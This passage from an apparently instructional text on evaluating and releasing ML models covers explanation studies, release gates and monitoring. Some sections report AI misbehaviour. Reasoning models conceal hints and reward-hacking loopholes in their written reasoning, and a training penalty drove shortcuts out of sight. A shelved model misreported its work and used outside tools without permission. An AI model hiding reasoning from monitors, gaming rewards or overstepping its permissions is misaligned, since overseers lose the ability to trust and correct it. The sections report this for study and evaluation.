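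| Investigator's tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied text completions, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied samples of what a user might write next | 53.2% |
| Many varied replies with the first words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three methods need no access to the model's internals. Each uses a second model to write many different prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat.

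Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on target models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of target. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence and the investigator failed to use it, so a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the same tools.

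*Pando* (2026) examines when access to a model's internals should matter. It trained 720 language models to follow randomly chosen decision rules of up to four steps, based on ten input fields. When the models explained their rules faithfully, prompting predicted their decisions as well as or better than every internal method, and most internal methods added nothing.

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team also reported negative results for sparse autoencoders. It found that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, and it made its autoencoder research a lower priority. The persona study suggests that autoencoders may still be useful when nobody yet knows which behaviour to look for, because they can supply candidate explanations without the labelled examples that a probe needs.

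All these games rely on planted behaviours. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results can vary greatly with how researchers plant a behaviour, and it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones. A release team with access to a model's internals can therefore use them as an additional source of hypotheses after trying varied prompts and edited inputs. A clinic that rents its model from a vendor usually has no such access, but it can still test whether deleting a line from a message changes the score.

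## Giving reviewers explanations they can check

Developers who doubt an explanation can edit the input and run the model again. The reviewer who approves a model and the nurse who works with it often cannot, so an explanation helps them only if they can compare it with something they know or can look up. In several experiments, people accepted wrong outputs even when the explanation should have raised doubts.

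### What each person has to verify

The reviewer has to predict how the model will treat messages that nobody has written yet, so they need faithful explanations, meaning ones that identify what actually produced the output. Suppose the software attributes a high score to "chest pain" when the model responded to the line that receptionists add. The patient still gets the right call, but a reviewer who believes the explanation will expect the model to keep working after the receptionists stop adding the line.

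The nurse has to decide about one patient. If the software highlights the sentence "my left arm has been numb since breakfast", she can read it and call. It matters little to her whether that sentence produced the score, because it is a good reason to call either way.

| | Reviewer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model, or keep it in service | Call this patient today, or not |
| Has to verify | What the model relies on across many messages, and where it fails | Whether this message contains a reason to call |
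| Useful explanation | The curves of a readable model, results of deletion tests, weak slices with example messages | The words in the message, or the entry in the record, that justify a call |
| Supporting material | Model version, test messages, labelling rules and scripts | A link to the full message and the record |

If a document states that deleting the reception line from 300 urgent messages raised misses from 5 to 60, a colleague with those messages and the same model version can repeat the test. A reviewer can't check the statement that the model "concentrates on symptoms", because it doesn't describe a test.

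### Seeing inside the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. It reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression. Everyone who had this help saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's formula, with either two features or eight.

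People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the prediction was too high. People who could see the formula, including the bathroom term, corrected the prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

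Two changes seemed to help. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula had overloaded people with information. The participants were lay people who spent a few minutes on the task, so a trained reviewer with a week to study the formula might well do better. Both changes are easy to make in the nurse's case. She can read the message before she sees the score, and the software can mark messages unlike those in the training data.

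### Explanations and over-reliance

Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight such results and point out that in each, the AI did better alone than with a person. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they don't understand its answers.

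Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. These are the results for beer reviews.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
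| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw highlighted words as an explanation | 88% |

People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. Nor did replacing the software's highlights with ones a researcher had chosen by hand. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

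People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to any of this. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked explanations found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

A small net effect on accuracy can accompany a larger change in harm. Suppose a model gives 840 right outputs and 160 wrong ones, and explanations raise people's acceptance of the right outputs from 90% to 95% and of the wrong outputs from 40% to 60%.

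| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected | 84 | 42 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 64 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Harm, if accepting a wrong output counts three times | 276 | 330 |

Accuracy rises by a point and harm rises by a fifth. A trial of explanations therefore has to report right and wrong outputs separately.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

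*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether explanations reveal a planted fault. In it, 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. Each saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

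| Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in points | No explanation | Heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

For the biased model, heat maps made a difference of 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the faults to be obvious, with maps that highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted low bone density for patients over 80.

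A clinician who sees three such maps among nine cases is unlikely to notice a pattern, but a reviewer who sorted 300 of them by patient age might quickly see that the model was focusing on bones in elderly patients. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this kind of review, so their result is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model, but weaker evidence against relying on reviewers.

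### Newer trials and reviews

Language models can explain their answers in words, and the most favourable recent trial used such explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group shown the reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group working alone (interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

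Part of that gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. But on the cases where GPT-4's correctness did not depend on the format, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the difference was not significant. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most.

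Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Those who saw the diagnosis without reasoning did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the few words around it were correct. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did worse, repeating its wrong first choice in at least 63% of cases.

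Reviews of the medical literature are no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. Its firmer finding was that clinicians did substantially worse when the AI was wrong.

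### When checking is cheaper than solving

These results are easier to understand if we ask what the person learns from the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares the best accuracy possible using both a person's own judgement and the explanation with the best possible using the judgement alone. If the two are nearly equal, the explanation can't help much, however it is presented. The paper reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations improved people's decisions about deceptive texts. When people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations added almost nothing to what they had already seen for themselves.

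The usefulness of an explanation also depends on how much effort it takes to check. A highlighted word in a short review is hard to evaluate without reading the review, and anyone who has read the review no longer needs the highlight. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of effort in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People gained little from explanations when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Mazes are an unusually clear test case because anyone can follow a proposed path and see whether it hits a wall.

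At the clinic, a quoted symptom comes close to this. Model B flags 800 of the 10,000 messages. Checking all the flags takes 40 hours if a nurse needs three minutes to read each message and the patient's record, but under seven hours if she needs 30 seconds to read a highlighted sentence in context. She has to see the surrounding words because a highlight on "chest pain" would mislead her if the patient wrote "no chest pain".

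Reviewers can't use this shortcut for the 9,200 messages that the model leaves in the queue. A single sentence can be enough to show that a message is urgent, but reviewers have to read the whole message to confirm that it isn't. Checking the explanations for these messages would therefore take as long as reading them all, about 460 hours, so the clinic should instead check a sample of the queue for urgent messages that the model missed.

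### Readable models or explained ones

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that in high-stakes work the model itself should be the explanation. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the reader can't tell which decisions those are.

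Rudin also argues that opaque models are not much more accurate than readable ones when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

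The philosopher Alex John London had argued a few months earlier that medicine often can't meet such a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. On this view, a release team should demand careful validation of a model for a particular use, but doesn't need to understand how the model works. The pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective shows how the two positions differ. It would have passed any test on held-out patients, but a doctor found the fault by reading a rule. London could rightly answer that the model should have been validated by a trial of the decisions it would lead to, but such a trial would have put asthma patients at risk to find a fault that could be found by reading.

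A second objection is that readable models may not be readable enough. In the apartment experiments, people shown a two-feature formula were worse at noticing a large mistake. Andrew Bell and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in two areas of public policy, people understood black-box models with explanations about as well as interpretable models. Participants in these studies had a short time with each model. Rudin's argument is stronger for a reviewer, who can go through every term with a specialist and change the ones that look wrong.

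How much accuracy developers lose by using a readable model depends on the data and on which readable model they try. In the pneumonia project, logistic regression did clearly worse than neural networks, but the later additive model did slightly better than a random forest. Readable models are harder to make accurate for text and images, though logistic regression did well in the crisis detector for patients' chat messages.

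The clinic can train the best readable model it can and compare its errors with model B's on the clinic's own messages. Suppose the readable model's errors total 1,450 units and model B's total 1,300, a difference of 150. If model B relies on the reception line, its total would rise by 1,045 units once the line disappeared. If a fault of that size is the main worry, and reviewers would find and remove it in the readable model, the readable model is the better choice when the chance that model B has an undetected one is above 150/1,045, or about 14%.

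### A language model's written reasoning

The steps a reasoning model writes before answering may not fully explain its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, or metadata containing the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards for wrong answers by using a loophole. It learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

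Those models are nearly two years old, and the rates may not hold for current ones. Training can also make reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of them in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

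If those signs track the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were later 126, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

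Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the chance to monitor a model's written reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. One such decision is whether to use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra uses this technique. According to a news report summarised in the blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems*, it can make written reasoning less faithful, though nobody had observed this problem with Astra in practice.

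A reviewer can therefore learn more from what the reasoning mentions than from what it omits. If a model writes that it chose "urgent" because reception had forwarded the message, that is a good lead, and deleting the line will test it. Silence is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the line decided a given output, and the model mentions such things 25% of the time. If the reasoning doesn't mention the line, the chance falls only to

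0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%.

Reading many cases helps only if the model's explanations mention this kind of shortcut reasonably often. Suppose the line determined 20 outputs. If each explanation independently has a 25% chance of mentioning it, the chance that none of them do is 0.3%. If each has a 2% chance, that figure rises to 67%.

The clinic can measure the rate by repeating the hint experiment on its own model. Suppose developers add the reception line to 500 harmless messages, and 40 labels change to "urgent". If the reasoning mentions the line in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%, with an interval of 14% to 40%. The developers should first run the unchanged messages twice, as in the perturbation tests. The result applies only to that kind of hint.

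The nurse can use written reasoning if each step points to something she can check, such as a quotation from the message or a date in the patient's record. She doesn't need to know whether the reasoning is faithful, because these details are useful to her even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

### Planting a fault

Before a release team counts explanations as evidence, it can test whether they help its own reviewers find a fault that it has planted.

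1. Ask a few reviewers to judge a model without explanations, and note what they miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends such a pilot, so that the explanations can supply what people lack.
2. Train one copy of the model with a known fault, such as reliance on the reception line, and one without it. Confirm by deletion that the fault changes outputs in the first copy and not in the second.
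3. Write down the detection rate that would justify using the explanations.
4. Choose reviewers who did not build the model, and assign them at random to see explanations or not. Give both groups the same cases, predictions and time.
5. Have each reviewer accept or reject each copy and name the suspected fault.

The sound copy is essential. Suppose 45 reviewers in each group judge both copies.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
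|---|---|---|
| Faulty copy rejected | 14 of 45 (31%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Sound copy rejected | 5 of 45 (11%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |

Explanations appear to double the detection rate, but reviewers also rejected far more sound models. In both groups, the rejection rate was 20 points higher for the faulty copy than for the sound one, so the explanations may have made people more suspicious without making them better judges. Similarly, in the previous section's study of unknown signals, influence functions lowered ratings of both the normal model and the faulty one. The faults that reviewers named help to distinguish greater suspicion from better judgement. If 20 of the 27 reviewers named the reception line, compared with 3 of the 14, the explanations did lead people to the fault.

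Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of reviewers who find a fault, with 80% power, takes about 42 reviewers per group. A vendor or hospital group could run a test that large, but a clinic could not. A small test can still expose a useless explanation. If six reviewers see the explanation and none finds the fault, the true detection rate is probably below 40%.

To test explanations for nurses, the team should mix wrong outputs into an ordinary batch of messages and count how often nurses override the wrong outputs and how often they override the correct ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the study could not measure over-reliance.

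Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because the team tends to choose faults it can imagine. The team should include at least one fault with no visible mark, such as a dependence on message length. If reviewers miss even the reception line when the explanation highlights it, the team should leave the explanations out of its evidence and use the deletion tests instead.

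## Combining the results into a release decision

By this stage a release team has results on cost, slices, calibration, perturbations and explanations, and one model seldom does best on all of them. A release gate is a rule for combining these results that the team sets before seeing them, because a team that waits can nearly always find a reason to excuse a bad one.

### Why a weighted score is not enough

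The simplest way to combine results is to give each one a weight and add them up. Suppose the clinic is considering replacing model B with model D. On the 10,000 test messages, model D is right on 9,650 and model B on 9,600. But on the 500 messages from patients writing in a second language, accuracy falls from 80% with model B to 74% with model D. If accuracy on this slice has weight w and overall accuracy has weight 1 − w, model D gains 0.5 × (1 − w) points and loses 6w points, so it scores higher when w is below 1/13 (about 7.7%). The clinic would approve model D with a weight of 5%, which is the slice's share of the messages, and reject it with a weight of 10%, but nobody there could justify choosing one weight over the other.

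Total cost has better-grounded weights, but it still lets gains for some patients offset losses for others. A minimum level prevents this, because a model that falls below it fails no matter how well it does elsewhere.

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests used at Google, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals rather than a weighted total. A team with totals of 6, 5, 5 and 1 therefore scores 1, although its average is 4.25. The rubric associates a score of 1 with possible "serious holes in reliability".

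Within a section, however, every test counts the same, so a team can skip the check on slices of the data and make up the point by tuning its model's settings. The score measures how thoroughly a team tests, so it cannot replace limits on the results. It is still a useful check on the team's process. In a survey of several dozen Google teams, no test was used by more than 80% of them, and one team realised only during its interview that it could not tell whether its global service was making poor predictions in a single country.

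Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* comes closer to a release gate. Each indicator, such as prediction accuracy or the freshness of the training data, has a target range, and an "agreement" combines the indicators into an overall pass or fail. Some indicators are weak measures, however. The one for interpretability records whether each prediction has an explanation and the confidence assigned to it, so a model could pass with high-confidence explanations that are wrong. Uber reports a 60% improvement in the overall prediction performance of its models, but without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of that came from the framework.

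### Negative flips

Breck and colleagues suggest that release tests set both an absolute limit for each slice, such as an error rate below 5%, and a limit on the change from the previous model, such as one percentage point. Without the absolute limit, ten releases in a row could each lose one point and pass, for a total loss of ten points. The limit on change blocks a release that is much worse than the previous one but still within the absolute limit.

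Comparing models case by case shows more than comparing their averages. The table gives model B's result first and model D's second.

| | Second language (500) | Other messages (9,500) | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong under B, right under D | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Right under B, wrong under D | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% → 74% | 96.8% → 97.7% | 96% → 96.5% |
| Urgent messages missed | 10 → 16 | 40 → 29 | 50 → 45 |
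| Needless callbacks | 90 → 114 | 260 → 191 | 350 → 305 |
| Total cost | 280 → 418 | 1,020 → 742 | 1,300 → 1,160 |

A negative flip is a case that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong. Model D has 100 negative flips, a rate of 1%, hidden by a net accuracy gain of half a percentage point. These errors matter beyond their number because people learn where they can trust a model. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update that makes a model more accurate can still make the person and model together less accurate, if the new errors fall where users have stopped checking.

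Some negative flips are arbitrary, since a new random seed is enough to change which cases a network gets wrong. Sijie Yan and colleagues, who studied the problem in image classifiers in 2021, proposed a training method called focal distillation. It adds a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs,

loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (α + β × 1(old model right on case i)) × distance between old and new outputs on case i.

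The extra weight β applies only where the old model was right, so training puts less weight on copying its mistakes. They also found that ensembles, which average several networks, produce fewer negative flips because averaging cancels much of the arbitrary variation. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times the computation for each message, which would probably be practical for a clinic but might not be for a search engine. Neither method would necessarily help the second-language patients, since all 30 flips in their slice are in the same direction, which suggests a fault in the training data.

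### Showing that a candidate is no worse

Model D has a lower total cost than model B, but the difference could be luck. Of its 150 repairs, 15 are urgent messages that model B missed, and of its 100 negative flips, 10 are newly missed urgent messages. The cost therefore changes by 19 units on 25 messages and by 1 unit on 225. With d_i for the change on message i, the standard error of the total is

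√(Σ d_i² − (Σ d_i)² / n) = √(9,250 − 140² / 10,000) = 96 units.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from a saving of 328 units to a loss of 48, so the test doesn't prove that model D costs less.

A non-inferiority test requires only evidence that the candidate is not worse by more than a margin m. The candidate passes if the upper end of the interval for the difference in cost is below m. Suppose the clinic has set m at 130 units, which is a tenth of model B's cost and about the cost of seven missed urgent messages. Model D passes because the upper end of its interval, 48, is below 130.

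Showing non-inferiority is different from finding "no significant difference", which a team can achieve just by testing too little. If the clinic had used 1,000 messages and seen the same proportions, the interval would run from a saving of 74 units to a loss of 46. The difference would not be significant, yet model D's total could be 35% higher than model B's 130 units. Model D would fail the non-inferiority test, because a loss of 46 units exceeds the margin of 13 for 1,000 messages.

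The margin has to suit the size of the test set. A candidate that truly cost the same as model B, and disagreed with it as often as model D does, would pass 27% of the time with 10,000 messages and 77% of the time with 40,000. A candidate that truly saved 140 units would pass about 80% of the time with 10,000. The gate therefore favours the incumbent, which seems reasonable when the incumbent works tolerably, but the clinic should know this before it sets the margin. Fewer disagreements between the models would also make the estimates more precise. If model D had made 55 repairs and 5 negative flips, the interval for its half-point gain in accuracy would be 0.35 to 0.65 points instead of 0.19 to 0.81.

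### The effect of many conditions

Each condition in a gate can fail a sound model by chance. If there are k independent conditions and each wrongly fails a sound model with probability α, the chance of at least one false failure is

1 − (1 − α)^k.

Because a candidate has to pass every condition, adding conditions never makes it easier for a bad model to get through, but it does make it harder for a good one. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent conditions, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. After enough of these false failures, the team may get used to overruling the release gate and overrule it when a failure is real.

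The remedy is to let only a few conditions block a release and report everything else for discussion. A looser limit also helps. For example, the clinic could fail a candidate only if its second-language accuracy is more than 2 points below model B's. A candidate that is truly as accurate as model B, but disagrees with it on 30 of the 500 messages, would then fail by chance about 2% of the time.

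The team should also decide beforehand what happens after a failure. If the team can keep retesting on new messages, a model with a 20% chance of passing each test has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A defensible rule is to allow one retest, on a larger set and only after a documented change to the model.

### The clinic's gate and its decision

The clinic writes down these conditions before anyone runs model D on the test messages. It also records the model version, the test set, the reviewer's name and the rule for retests.

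| Condition | Limit | Model D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on second-language messages | At least 75% | 74% | Fail |
| The same, compared with model B | At most 2 points lower | 6 points lower | Fail |
| Extra misses when the reception line is deleted from 300 urgent messages | At most 10 | 4 | Pass |
| Urgent messages left waiting, compared with the number the scores predict | At most 1.5 times | 45 against 40 | Pass |
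| Cost of 1,000 messages with typing errors added | At most 297 units, model B's figure | 210 units | Pass |
| Total cost compared with model B, upper end of the interval | Less than 130 units higher | 48 units higher | Pass |

Sensitivity on second-language messages is not a blocking condition, because 25 urgent messages are too few to support a limit. The reviewer still considers it, and the number of urgent messages caught has fallen from 15 to 9.

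The clinic rejects model D. The 74% alone would be a weak reason, since its interval of about 70% to 78% includes the limit. The fall of 6 points is much stronger evidence, with an interval of 3.9 to 8.1 points. These patients were already the worst served, and the saving of 278 units on other messages does not benefit them.

Rejecting model D doesn't make model B acceptable, because model B would fail the condition on the reception line with 55 extra misses. The reviewer should therefore ask whether a different system could use model D safely. If a nurse read every second-language message, at the earlier cost of 0.5 units each, those messages would cost 250 units and the total would be 742 + 250 = 992, well below model B's 1,300. The team thought of this arrangement after seeing the results, so it has to pass the gate on fresh messages. The clinic would also need a reliable way to recognise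 second-language messages when they arrive.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers raised in internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal's first report. OpenAI did so even though the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, according to the Journal's article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

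Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved a model in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it had also regressed by pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

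The decision has the form of a gate that compares the new model with the existing one and gives no credit for gains in other areas. Outsiders can't tell from that phrase how high the bar was or when OpenAI set it. It also helped that OpenAI could fall back on GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). A company with nothing on the market would have been under more pressure to release.

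OpenAI set out its requirements that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its earlier guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call these an aspiration and acknowledge that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes the evidence as fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and discusses the limits of each.

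OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older document, sets the clearest minimum standard. Under it, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Greater capability doesn't exempt a model from this requirement, but "sufficiently" is a judgement, and the people who make it also want to ship products. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on one kind of deception.

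### What laws and standards require

The clinic had to choose every limit in its gate because the main rules name properties but don't set numerical limits. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose, which is close to a legal duty to have a release gate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and requires the provider to state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. It doesn't mention calibration, so a provider could report only a high AUROC. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires human oversight.

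These duties do not take effect until December 2027 for listed uses, which include credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The clinic's model might count as emergency triage, depending on how the clinic uses it. Developers of general-purpose models, however, have had obligations since August 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses the most serious risks under this part of the Act and under a Californian law. Since August 2026, providers of systems that talk to people have had to make clear that those systems are AI, which would affect the clinic's question-answering model if it operated in the EU.

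In the United States, the Federal Reserve's non-binding guidance on model risk leaves the choice of measures and limits to the bank. But banks have a binding duty to explain a refusal of credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons, and telling them that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, with no exception for complex models. A bank that generates its reasons with an attribution method should therefore test whether they are faithful to the model by changing each cited factor and running the model again.

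In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer must therefore set its acceptance criteria before it sees the results, but the guidance gives no general minimum for sensitivity or any other measure.

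Two sets of international standards supply vocabulary and methods. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, defines quality characteristics for AI systems, including robustness, transparency and the ability of a person to intervene. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. It includes a 2021 overview and a 2023 part on formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. Both sets are voluntary, and neither sets a minimum level of robustness.

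A universal limit would make little sense, since a sensitivity of 80% may be excellent for one use and unacceptably low for another. But without one, an organisation can choose limits that its model already meets. A reviewer, auditor or regulator should therefore ask when the team set each limit and how they derived it from the harm that errors would cause.

### Releasing in stages

Because even a careful offline test uses old data, teams often run the new model silently first, scoring live messages without acting on the scores. They then do a canary release, which gives the model a small share of the traffic and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Breck and colleagues report that canary releases catch many practical faults, such as a model that the live software can't load. They also report that Google's teams mostly used canary releases where their tools made it easy, and that one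 team without such tools tried it once and said it would never do so again.

A canary is much weaker at detecting a moderate rise in errors. Suppose the clinic sends 500 messages, 25 of them urgent, to a new model that should miss 10% of urgent messages. An alarm set at six or more misses would go off about 3% of the time if the model missed 10% as expected, and only 38% of the time if the true rate had doubled to 20%. The lack of an alarm therefore doesn't justify skipping any of the offline tests.

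### Monitoring when labels arrive late

After release, the clinic soon learns which callbacks were needless, because a nurse speaks to each patient. It may never learn about an urgent message that waited. Breck and colleagues recommend having people label a sample of live cases, and the clinic can do this efficiently by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. If message i has a known probability π_i of entering the sample, and y_i is 1 if it is urgent, the estimated number of urgent messages is

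Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the sample.

Model B leaves 9,200 of 10,000 messages waiting. Suppose nurses label half of the 1,200 waiting messages with the highest scores and one in 40 of the other 8,000, or 800 in all. If they find 18 urgent messages in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is 18 × 2 + 1 × 40 = 76 missed urgent messages. More than half of that estimate comes from one message, so the clinic should label more of the low-scoring messages before it raises an alarm.

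The scores themselves are available at once, and a change in their distribution can give an early warning. Banks often use the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (p_k − q_k) × ln(p_k / q_k),

where q_k is the share of cases in score group k at release and p_k is the share now. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable. Suppose model C's four groups shift from 80%, 10%, 6% and 4% of messages to 74%, 12%, 8% and 6%. The index is only 0.022, yet the share of messages scored 0.20 or more has risen from 10% to 14%, and the nurses have 40% more of them to handle. An alarm tied to workload would be more useful here. Neither alarm shows whether the model is at fault, because patients may simply be more seriously ill this month.

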